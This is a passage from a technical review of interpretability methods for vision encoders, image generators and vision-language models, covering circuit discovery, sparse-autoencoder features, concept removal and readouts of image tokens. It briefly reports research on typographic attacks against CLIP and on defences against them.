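Inpainting narrows the task further. The savannah is the same in both pictures, so edges that carry only information about the savannah make no difference, and the search cuts them. Żukowska and colleagues want this because it directs the search towards the object. But the cut edges still carry the savannah information, so the circuit is sufficient only when that information is also present. The absence of background edges from such a circuit is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't rely on backgrounds.

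A better-controlled visual task would have two competing answers and images showing each one. The synCUB pairs, in which an image generator changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, would fit. A circuit for "spotted or solid?" would have to respond to the breast, and always giving the same answer would score only 50%.

### Two runs, two circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of 128 pictures. They compared circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit, and got 0.6 to 0.8 for circuits of the same class. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 200 edges share 150 to 178 edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 20. The circuits clearly have a common core, and 34.5% of edges (presumably of those found at least once) appeared in at least 90% of the runs.

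They interpret the rest as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job, so a search should produce a distribution of circuits. This is plausible because if two edges carry the same signal, the search can cut either one but must then keep the other.

The alternative explanation is that the method is unstable. An edge whose effect is close to the threshold may survive with one sample and not with another, and each removal changes the conditions for all later tests. Two of the paper's results suggest this. Overlap rose steadily as the number of pictures increased from 8 to 128, as expected if sampling noise determined which edges survived. Edges that start at attention heads, which make up 1,872 of the 2,041 edges, were also the least stable.

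Both readings could be true, with redundancy making several circuits possible and noise determining which one appears in each run. Testing only the edges found in every run would help to distinguish the two readings. If these shared edges work alone, the other edges are unnecessary. If they fail although each complete circuit works, the edges that vary between runs are probably substitutes for one another.

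Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn a similar idea into a guarantee. They delete each picture with probability p, run any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and they leave out those on which the runs disagree. The resulting decisions hold, with 99.9% confidence, for any set of pictures that differs from the original by at most r additions, removals or swaps:

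```
r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋
```

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17 and r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change of one picture. Covering five changes at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the pictures in each run.

Their vision circuits consist of channels rather than edges. On ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, while ordinary circuits peaked at 83% with 70% of the channels. That seems to support the instability reading, because dropping the disputed components helped. However, the full model reached only 78%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the full model reached 7% and the certified circuits 94%. The certified circuits probably beat the full model largely because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its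 own class. Removing channels that support other classes therefore raises a circuit's score, even if a crocodile circuit, for example, would now misclassify many other animals as crocodiles.

The results on text are better evidence. On GPT-2 Small, certified circuits kept 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with 13% of the edges, while the uncertified method needed 30%. Anani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts substantially changed text circuits, so instability isn't limited to images.

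### Circuits made of features

An edge between head 5 and a later MLP doesn't say what travels along it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from SAE features instead. It trains an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and estimates how much an earlier feature u affects the class score m through a later feature d:

```
I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)
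```

The value u′ is the feature's median strength across the dataset. Starting from the class score, the method keeps the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on. It averages each feature over all the patches, which cuts the computation to a few seconds per image but loses information about where things are.

In the circuit for one picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector from features for contrast and lines, much as *Zoom In* and its follow-ups described for InceptionV1.

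The table gives faithfulness in percent, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit made of | ImageNet classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| SAE features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the correction removes some backward gradient paths and rescales others. The gradient methods that Żukowska and colleagues compared with Vi-CD had no such correction, so part of Vi-CD's tenfold advantage might disappear with better gradients.

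A circuit for a single picture, unlike a class circuit, can show that the model gave the right answer for a bad reason. In the circuit for a picture of a freight car, the features feeding the final "freight car" feature responded to wheels, a container and graffiti. The researchers found and removed one misleading feature, like the graffiti one, for each of seven classes. The model's ability to tell the real object from the misleading cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses each class's whole training set reached 0.917. The feature circuits still leave out attention, so they don't explain how the graffiti signal moves from patch to patch.

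*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to study how image encoders recognise abstract concepts. For example, an icon for "angry" may show fire and a frowning face. In the paper's circuits for CLIP, colours and shapes lead to objects such as fire, which lead to the abstract word. Three people judged 300 of the strongest links between a concrete concept and an abstract one. Among the links with a majority verdict, 75% were judged to have a specific relation to the abstract concept, compared with 23% for mismatched pairs.

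Adding strong noise to the paths that carried half of the circuit's total contribution cut the probability of the right word about sevenfold, while the same noise on random paths did almost nothing. But the circuit alone was not enough to restore the score, which also required 3–4% of the features outside it. Two design choices weaken the labels. The transcoders keep 1,024 features active for vectors of 768 numbers, so the code is dense. And a feature can be labeled only with things that a language model has already listed in the picture, so even a wrong label will look plausible.

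CLIP processes icons that spell out the word for a concept through a separate route, from strokes to letters to the concept. This route is much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

### Heads that read

Typographic attacks, which exploit CLIP's ability to read text in images, give circuit research a well-defined task. Photographs of the same object with and without a written word form a minimal pair, and CLIP's output matches either the object or the word.

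*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits CLIP's final image vector into the contributions that each attention head and MLP adds to the class token. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Most of the remaining direct contribution came from the last four attention layers.

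These contributions lie in the space that CLIP shares with text, so sentences can label them. For each head, the method picks from 3,498 sentences the one whose direction explains the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction and repeats. One head's top sentences were all about letters, while other heads' were about colours, counting or places. In one CLIP model, removing the heads for places raised accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, a dataset where backgrounds mislead the model, from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing random sets of ten heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries. In a larger CLIP model, removing the heads for places raised accuracy by only six points.

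Many heads have no clear role. For a convolutional version of CLIP, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) attributes this to the small number of heads, which means each one has to handle several concepts. The method also covers only direct contributions, which in Vi-CD's graph are the 157 edges that end at the output.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular attention heads cause an image encoder to respond to written words. They pasted words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the class token went to that strip. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model. In the most selective one, attention to the strip was also high for some unedited pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. Hufe and colleagues then switched off heads,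 starting with those that attended most to the strip. They skipped any that didn't help and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet pictures with misleading words added. In a model that classifies skin lesions, written words had cut accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off heads restored up to 19.

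Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the heads without labelled pictures. They train a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each head and check how similar the images that activate each feature are. Pictures that share a printed word usually have little else in common, so heads with low similarity are probably reading. In those heads, they make the class token attend only to itself. The figures below are average accuracies over five CLIP models, and the last three columns are sets of attacked pictures:

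| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix (learned text token) | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

This is one of the few cases in which a circuit-based method beats a trained alternative on a practical task, though the version in the last row needs labelled attack images to set its threshold.

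Vi-CD finds typographic circuits by treating the attacked picture as the original and the clean one as the corrupted input. Żukowska and colleagues then average the difference between the two runs at each component in the circuit and subtract that direction whenever it appears. The table shows the effect for circuits built from three kinds of attack:

| Circuit built from | Attack success (top-1) | Accuracy on clean pictures |
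|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The 90% drop in attack success is partly by design, because the paper reports the steering strength that produces it. The main finding is the loss of clean accuracy at that strength, which is a little over one point for two kinds of circuit and about seven for the bezel circuit. Steering random edges outside the circuit reduced attack success only once accuracy had collapsed. Random edges worked better in a second experiment, on a benchmark that inserts words for weapons into captions. Steering weapon circuits cut wrong matches from 11.7% to about 5%, while steering random edges cut them to about 9%, roughly 40% of the effect.

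The starting rates in the table are oddly similar. The paper reports elsewhere that "espresso" succeeds 47% of the time as a large word, 77% as many small words and 80% along the border, but in the steering results it starts at about 46% in all three conditions. Żukowska and colleagues probably tested all three defences against the large-word attack. If so, the border result shows how well a defence built on one layout works on another, and the defences remain untested against the stronger attacks. They also built a separate circuit for each of 13 attack words and report the results word by word, so it is unclear whether the defence for "espresso" would stop an attack that uses "church".

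Steering with Vi-CD worked even in early layers, whereas Hufe and colleagues found the heads that read written words in the second half of the layers. The results are compatible because Hufe and colleagues looked at the class token, which receives the word late, while Vi-CD also changes the patch vectors, where the word has to be processed first. VLMs such as LLaVA use the patch vectors as input, so protecting only the class token may leave the written word available to the language model, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge.

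## Finding and steering features in image generators

A diffusion model makes a picture by running one network many times, so a feature has a time step as well as a layer and a position in the picture.

### What repeated denoising changes

The generator uses the same weights at every step, and its inputs are the prompt, the step number and the picture from the previous step. In the first steps, the picture is still almost pure noise and the generator sets the layout. It adds detail in the last steps, so a feature for an eagle's beak has nothing to respond to at the start.

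Steering is harder to control when a model generates an image in several steps than in a single pass, because later steps can build on a small change or remove it. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried to delete objects by subtracting their features. A common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture, probably because the network reads the prompt again at every step and the prompt still asked for the object. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) steered FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, at only the first five of seven steps, because steering at all seven caused visible artifacts.

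Many generators also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

```
noise = n_without + w·(n_with − n_without)
```

Suppose w is 7.5, a common setting, and adding a feature shifts the network's output by δ. If a researcher adds the feature in both passes, the difference between them doesn't change and the result shifts by only δ. Adding it only in the prompted pass shifts the result by 7.5δ, and also subtracting it in the other pass increases the shift to 14δ. Surkov and colleagues do both for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, because the effects inhibited each other when they added the feature in both passes. Steering strengths from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies handle the two passes in the same way.

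### Where to put the dictionary

The text encoder is the easiest place to train a dictionary of features, because it runs once per prompt and its tokens are pieces of words. Olson and colleagues steered a generator with such a dictionary. But steering this way changes the instructions the generator receives, and Shabalin and colleagues argue that a dictionary trained on the text encoder is less likely to reveal the concepts the generator itself uses. The other option is to train the dictionary on the denoising network.

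Older denoising networks are U-Nets, which shrink the picture's grid in stages, process it at a narrow bottleneck and enlarge it again. Some stages contain transformer blocks with cross-attention, which lets positions in the picture attend to words in the prompt. Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four such blocks, using what the block adds to the residual stream.

Diffusion transformers have a residual stream throughout, but they can still be hard for SAEs because their activations can vary far more in some directions than in others. On FLUX.1, an ordinary SAE could explain over 60% of the variance while more than 99% of its features were dead. Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every principal component had equal variance, and the share of dead features fell below 30%.

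*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch in 150 SAEs trained on two diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. One top-k SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training generally brought more features into use.

### One dictionary for many steps

Surkov and colleagues avoided training across many generation steps by using SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to produce an image in one to four steps. They generated images for 1.5 million prompts in a single step each. With a grid of 16 by 16 positions, this gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best dictionaries have 5,120 features, with 160 active for each vector. Without further training, these dictionaries still explained much of the variance in four-step SDXL Turbo and in ordinary SDXL with 20 steps. Most active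 features also stayed active from one step to the next. Good reconstruction at other steps makes training on a single step reasonable, but it doesn't prove that a feature means the same thing early and late in generation.

Another approach is to tell the SAE which step it is looking at. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, rescale and shift each activation by amounts that depend on the step:

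```
x_mod = x·(1 + scale) + shift
```

They tested this on PixArt, a diffusion transformer. Squared error on held-out pictures fell by about a sixth. Cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction rose only from 0.935 to 0.944, whereas training an ordinary SAE on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens raised it to 0.962. The stated sparsity is 5%. If that is the share of features active at once, about 3,700 of the 73,728 features fire on each token, which is not very sparse.

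Neither design records when something entered the picture. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, treat the whole denoising run as one object. They take six of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 50 steps and join the activations at one position into a single long vector. Much of this vector is redundant, since a linear map from each sampled step predicts 67% of the variance in the next. A dictionary trained on it would use most of its features for content that merely carries over, so they subtract the prediction first:

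```
rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ·aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)
```

The SAE then trains on the first activation and the five remainders. Suppose some content appears at the fourth sampled step and stays, giving activations of 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4. If the linear map copies values forward, the SAE's inputs are 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, and it can represent the content's appearance with a feature tied to that one step.

To test this, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A linear classifier then had to identify the step from the change in feature strengths, with chance at 0.25. The table compares four designs:

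| Dictionary | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, best five | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, predictions subtracted | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Whole run, raw activations | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| One per step, predictions subtracted | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One shared by all steps | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Separate dictionaries locate the switch best because each feature belongs to one step, so the features that change show when the switch happens. But nothing links a feature in one dictionary to its counterpart in the next.

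The benefit of subtracting predictions depends partly on the measure used. By the paper's main measure, 64% of the features act mainly at one transition between sampled steps when predictions are subtracted, compared with 4% when the dictionary is trained on raw activations. That measure uses the same linear maps as the training. When it uses plain differences between steps instead, the figures are 59% and 37%.

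A classifier that used the activations directly did better than one that used the features (0.60 against 0.54, when both ignored the size of the change). On a diffusion transformer, where the experimenters switched the category of the picture and chance was 0.33, the new dictionary did better, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 for the activations and 0.51 for a dictionary in the style of TIDE. Yeung and colleagues leave open what the features mean and whether they cause anything.

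### Where and when a generator stores meaning

Probes can show where a generator represents information without using a dictionary. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added noise to real photographs, passed them through several generators with an empty prompt and trained a small classifier on the activations. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier identified cat and dog breeds with 70.0% accuracy from the bottleneck and 88.6% from the second upsampling stage. Accuracy dropped sharply at the next stage, which may be more involved in drawing pixels. A middle block of a diffusion transformer also reached 88.6%. Breeds were easiest to identify when the images had almost no noise, while accuracy on a dataset of more distinct objects was highest with somewhat more noise.

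The classifier has four convolutional layers, so it may compute part of the answer itself. Its results are still stronger evidence than those from the top-k SAEs in the same paper. Kim and colleagues judged a feature's purity by the spread of the category numbers among its top ten pictures. With 37 breeds, ten random pictures would have a spread of about 10, and the features had spreads between 8.6 and 9.9. The numbering is also arbitrary, so a feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 looks purer than one that mixes 3 and 30.

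Two studies of U-Nets found that the block most useful for changing objects comes just before the one most useful for changing styles. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found that the features most relevant to changing objects came from one block on the upward path, and those for colour, material, background and style came from the next. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, tried several blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and removed objects most effectively at one block and styles at the next. Features from SDXL Turbo's bottleneck had little effect on the picture. Yeung and colleagues trained their dictionary on the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it may be more useful for recording changes than for making them.

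Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a more direct way to find where a generator stores knowledge. In 2023 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues corrupted the prompt's embedding with noise, then restored the clean activations of one component at a time to see which brought back the missing style or object. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, restoring the first layer of the text encoder was enough, but in the U-Net the knowledge was spread across many components.

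The following year, the same group reported that tracing no longer found a clear location in SDXL. Giving a different prompt to only a few cross-attention layers worked better. According to Cywiński and Deja's summary, this consistently altered styles, objects or facts.

That experiment doesn't carry over directly to FLUX.1, where words and image patches share the same attention layers. In 2025 Arman Zarei and colleagues used a different method on the diffusion transformers PixArt, FLUX and SANA, and found blocks that causally affect particular kinds of knowledge. Knowledge is therefore still partly localised in these models, but the early result about the text encoder's first layer is a poor guide to newer models.

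### Steering towards a target

Closely matched pairs of pictures for causal experiments are easier to get from image generators than from photographs, because a researcher can keep the starting noise and change one word of the prompt. Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench from 296 such pairs. One pair uses the prompt "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation model outlines both animals, because changing the word can also change the layout. The method then finds the features that differ most between the two outlined regions and transfers them from one run into the other.

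A good method makes the result match the new prompt while changing the rest of the picture as little as possible. SAE features achieved a better trade-off than neurons or a plain steering baseline in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting an object. The steering baseline, which moved the whole activation from one outline to the other, was also highly effective, and the SAE's results approached it as the number of transferred features grew. The SAE's advantage is that it gives control over how much to transfer.

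RIEBench selects features using the picture the edit is meant to produce. Xu and colleagues remove that requirement in *D-Scope*. For each feature, they embed the 64 patches on which it fires most with SigLIP 2 and average the embeddings. A request such as "red dress" then retrieves the feature whose average is closest to the request's embedding. This is often a feature for dresses, so a second version first subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress". The method adds the chosen direction inside an outline of the dress at every step.

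The table gives results for SANA-Sprint, one of the one-step generators, on 1,000 edits. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the outlined region and the request. The last column measures the visible change elsewhere in the picture, so lower is better:

| Method | Gain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 |
| Full activation difference between old and new prompt | 0.039 | 0.147 |
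| One feature, "red dress" minus "dress" | 0.033 | 0.166 |
| One feature, "red dress" | 0.026 | 0.164 |

The two bottom rows use the dictionary with the highest gain. One feature gives 86% of the gain from the full difference and disturbs the surroundings much less than a new prompt does. The same dictionaries also worked on the slower, many-step model that SANA-Sprint was derived from, where the best one again reached 86%.

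These gains are probably overstated. Xu and colleagues use SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, and for every edit they report the steering strength with the highest score. Picking the best of several strengths would make even a random direction look somewhat useful, and the benchmark's main results include no random directions for comparison.

Steering can also depend on the prompt. In Shabalin and colleagues' examples from FLUX.1, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suggest that a later layer can adjust only what earlier layers have already started to generate. Negative steering removed small details at most, and it needed more complex prompts. Huang and colleagues show selected examples of edits such as ageing a face, and concede that the results don't yet match those of highly optimised editing tools.

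### Removing a concept

Developers have a practical reason to delete concepts, since generators can produce pornography or copy an artist's style. Cywiński and Deja trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 activations from all 50 steps. To find the features for a concept, they compute each feature's share of total activity on pictures with the concept and subtract its share on pictures without it. They then multiply the strength z of a selected feature, whenever it is above average, by a negative number γ and by the feature's mean strength μ on the concept:

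```
z_new = γ·μ·z
```

With γ = −1, μ = 2 and z = 3, the new strength is −6. This pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of just removing the feature, as a strength of zero would. Feature strengths were never negative during the SAE's training. The method also edits both the prompted and the unprompted pass. Equal shifts to the two passes partly cancel, which may be one reason the method needs such strong multipliers.

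The UnlearnCanvas benchmark covers 20 objects in 50 styles. Its classifiers check whether the unwanted concept is gone and whether the others remain. For styles, SAeUron averaged 97.9%, compared with 91.2% for the best of nine other methods. For objects, it came second to SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept.

A removal counts as successful when the classifier fails to recognise the object in the picture, so a ruined picture also passes. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how often this kind of steering damages the picture. They also tried using the SAE only to detect the concept. Wherever the concept's features fire, and in the neighbouring patches, their method replaces the vector with that of a random patch from elsewhere in the same picture.

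The table gives percentages for objects. SAEmnesia and G-SAE are dictionaries whose training uses concept labels:

| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average of these three | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn (fine-tuning) | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 | not given |
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 16.3 |
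| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |

Without any removal, only 2% of pictures had artifacts. These counts came from a vision-language model, which seems to have missed many artifacts. On a smaller set, people found artifacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model found them in 40%. Cassano and colleagues trace the damage to activations outside the generator's normal range. At a typical steering strength, between 45% and 100% of the steered vectors had lengths not found among the generator's own vectors.

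Replacing patches avoids much of this damage, but it depends on finding all the relevant patches. When Cassano and colleagues left out the neighbouring patches, the removal rate with SAeUron's features fell from 85% to 49%. With the SDXL Turbo dictionaries from *One-Step is Enough*, steering and replacing patches each removed only 14% of objects, which is consistent with those dictionaries' weakness at deleting objects.

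The best SAE-based method beats SalUn by one point on average, and it needs labels. A linear probe trained on those labels could also mark the patches to replace, so the obvious next experiment is to compare the SAE and the probe as detectors, using the same replacement step.

Resistance to deliberate attack is less certain. Cywiński and Deja reported that SAeUron lost very little effectiveness when an attacker optimised a few extra tokens at the start of the prompt. When Cassano and colleagues used this attack to test object removal, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 84% to 34%. Replacing patches had a removal rate of 28% under the same attack. An SAE that edits activations during generation also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can switch the SAE off.

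### Concepts that generators leave out

A dictionary can also describe what a generator fails to produce. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, the dataset behind many open generators, and had four models draw each caption. They encoded the real and the generated pictures with DINOv2 and an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features, and compared each feature's average strength in the two sets:

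```
δ = sigmoid(average on generated − average on real)
```

A value below 0.1 means that the generator suppresses a concept, and a value above 0.9 means that it exaggerates the concept. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles (a correlation of 0.82). The profiles of the other two generators, PixArt and Kandinsky, were less similar to that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46). Concepts that are rare in real pictures tended to show larger gaps.

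Vague captions explain some of the gaps, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. If a caption doesn't mention the bird feeder in a photograph, nothing prompts the generator to draw one. Whether a feature crosses a threshold also depends on the scale of the feature strengths. By the formula, δ falls below 0.1 only if the average strength drops by about 2.2, and a rare feature's average may be too low to drop that far even if the feature disappears completely.

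The method treats each generator as a black box. It finds missing content that a person might not think to look for, but it doesn't show whether the generator lacks a concept internally or represents it but fails to draw it.

### What the output picture can confirm

With a generator, anyone can see whether steering changed the picture as intended, so the standard for interventions is easier to check than with an encoder. But the picture doesn't confirm the feature's label. Suppose a feature labelled "tiger" produces a tiger when a researcher strengthens it on a picture of a cat. The feature might normally fire on any orange stripes, and the cat may have supplied the rest of the tiger. Xu and colleagues draw a related distinction between the pictures that activate a feature and what its direction writes into the model.

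Methods for testing feature labels are less developed for image generators than for encoders. Shabalin and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each feature from the images that activated it most, with the active regions painted blue, and then judge whether other images matched the label. SAE features scored better than most single neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. The scores did not reflect a difference that matters for steering. A second kind of dictionary scored about the same as the SAE, but its features mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's captured objects such as hats and faces.

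A feature in an image generator may respond to the word "dog" in the prompt rather than to a dog in the picture, a problem that encoders don't have. Cywiński and Deja guarded against this by reading features from the pass without a prompt. About two selected features per object were enough to identify the object in most steps. Random features also did clearly better than chance.

The best evidence that SAEs are useful here is SAeUron's removal of styles, where an SAE beat nine alternatives on a task that developers care about. Nobody has checked those images for artifacts as thoroughly as the ones with objects removed. For editing, a single SAE feature is more precise than a new prompt but does slightly worse than the difference in activations between two prompts, which requires running the generator on both.

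All these dictionaries come from still-image generators. In a video generator, a feature would also have a position in time, and steering would have to stay consistent from frame to frame. In 2025, Jisu Nam and colleagues found that attention in particular layers of video diffusion transformers matches the same points across frames, and that the matching strengthens as denoising proceeds. Their result concerns attention, so it doesn't settle whether a dictionary trained on one denoising step or one frame would work for a whole clip.

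## Reading image tokens inside a language model

Image tokens inside a VLM's language model look like the easiest place to reuse text tools on pictures. The language model has a vocabulary, and researchers have already trained and labelled text SAEs for several open language models.

### Pictures as part of the prompt

Researchers call the bridge between the vision encoder and the language model the projector. It maps the encoder's vector v for each patch to a vector p of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The model then receives the image vectors and the embeddings e of the text as one sequence:

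```
pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)
input = [p₁, …, p_T, e₁, …, e_n]
```

In the simplest version, engineers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on captioned pictures. The loss depends only on how well the language model predicts the caption, so image tokens don't have to resemble words.

Image tokens share a residual stream with the words, and the attention heads and MLPs that process them were trained on text. This makes text tools worth trying, but image tokens could still occupy a part of the space that text never uses. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained projectors for nine combinations of three encoders and three language models. In all nine, the image token vectors were longer than the text token vectors, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

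### Three ways to find words for an image token

The simplest readout looks for the word whose input embedding E points in the most similar direction. The logit lens uses the output matrix W_U instead. LatentLens compares the image token with activations that the same language model produced while processing text:

```
nearest word embedding:  score(word w) = cos(h, E_w)
logit lens:              score(word w) = (W_U·h)_w
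LatentLens:              score(word t of phrase j, layer m) = cos(h, r(j,t,m))
```

Krojer and colleagues built the stored vectors r by running about three million short picture descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through each language model. They kept up to 20 examples of each vocabulary token at eight layers, which takes about 26 gigabytes. For an image token h at any layer, LatentLens finds the most similar stored vectors from any of the eight layers and returns the phrases they came from.

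For one patch, in a model that combines CLIP with the language model OLMo, the three readouts at layer 16 gave these top matches:

| Readout | Top three matches |
|---|---|
| Nearest word embedding | him, men, Boys |
| Logit lens | minority, mostly, oya |
| LatentLens | "man with balding head standing near cart"; a phrase about diners, "four of whom are toasting"; "older man sitting on wooden bench" |

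The word embeddings also provide a usable interpretation in this example. But in another randomly chosen example, from Qwen2 with SigLIP, LatentLens returned three phrases about drawings, while the nearest word embeddings were "There", "div" and "-cut".

A language model processes text from left to right, so the words after the matched word in a phrase can't have affected the stored vector. If the match in the first phrase is on "balding", the mention of the cart is irrelevant. The words before the match can affect the vector, but they may not describe the patch. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 matches and judged that the preceding words helped in 64%, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%.

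### How many tokens are readable

To compare the readouts, the researchers showed GPT-5 a picture with the patch and its eight neighbours outlined, along with the top five words from one readout. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the words named something in the outlined region, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers also judged 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84% of them.

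Over these nine models and six existing VLMs, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, the nearest word embedding 32% and the logit lens 24%. For the nine models, the results varied by layer and language model:

| Language model | Nearest word embedding | Logit lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% | under 25% in early layers, 60–80% in layers 24 and 30 | mostly 60–85%, about 53% in the last layer of some versions |
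| Llama3-8B | 20–50% | under 25% in early layers, no strong late rise with DINOv2 or SigLIP | roughly 60–85% |
| Qwen2-7B | under 20% | under 25% in early layers, no strong late rise with SigLIP | roughly 60–85% |

Each figure for one model and layer comes from 100 patches, so differences of less than about ten points mean little.

Among the existing VLMs, LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% on two larger models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues attributed the low scores to a few stored text vectors that had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension separately for images and text removed these "hubs", and the three models with the largest drops then scored about 50–80% at all layers. Anyone using LatentLens on a new model should therefore check whether the same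 phrases keep coming up for unrelated pictures.

### Why the older readouts miss so much

Image tokens have already passed through a vision encoder when they enter the language model, whereas word embeddings represent words before the model has processed any context. On entry, image tokens are usually most similar to text activations from the language model's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Image tokens also change slowly after that. In the nine models, they often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Comparing image tokens with input embeddings therefore matches them to the wrong stage of text processing.

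The logit lens has a different problem, because W_U is built to predict the next word. On a picture of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are sensible continuations but don't describe the patch. The tuned lens didn't solve this. Its average was below the logit lens's in three of four models, and in the fourth it was only 9%, compared with 7% for the logit lens. The tuned lens learns to match each layer's reading to the model's final prediction at the same position. That may be a poor target at image positions, because the model never learned to predict words there.

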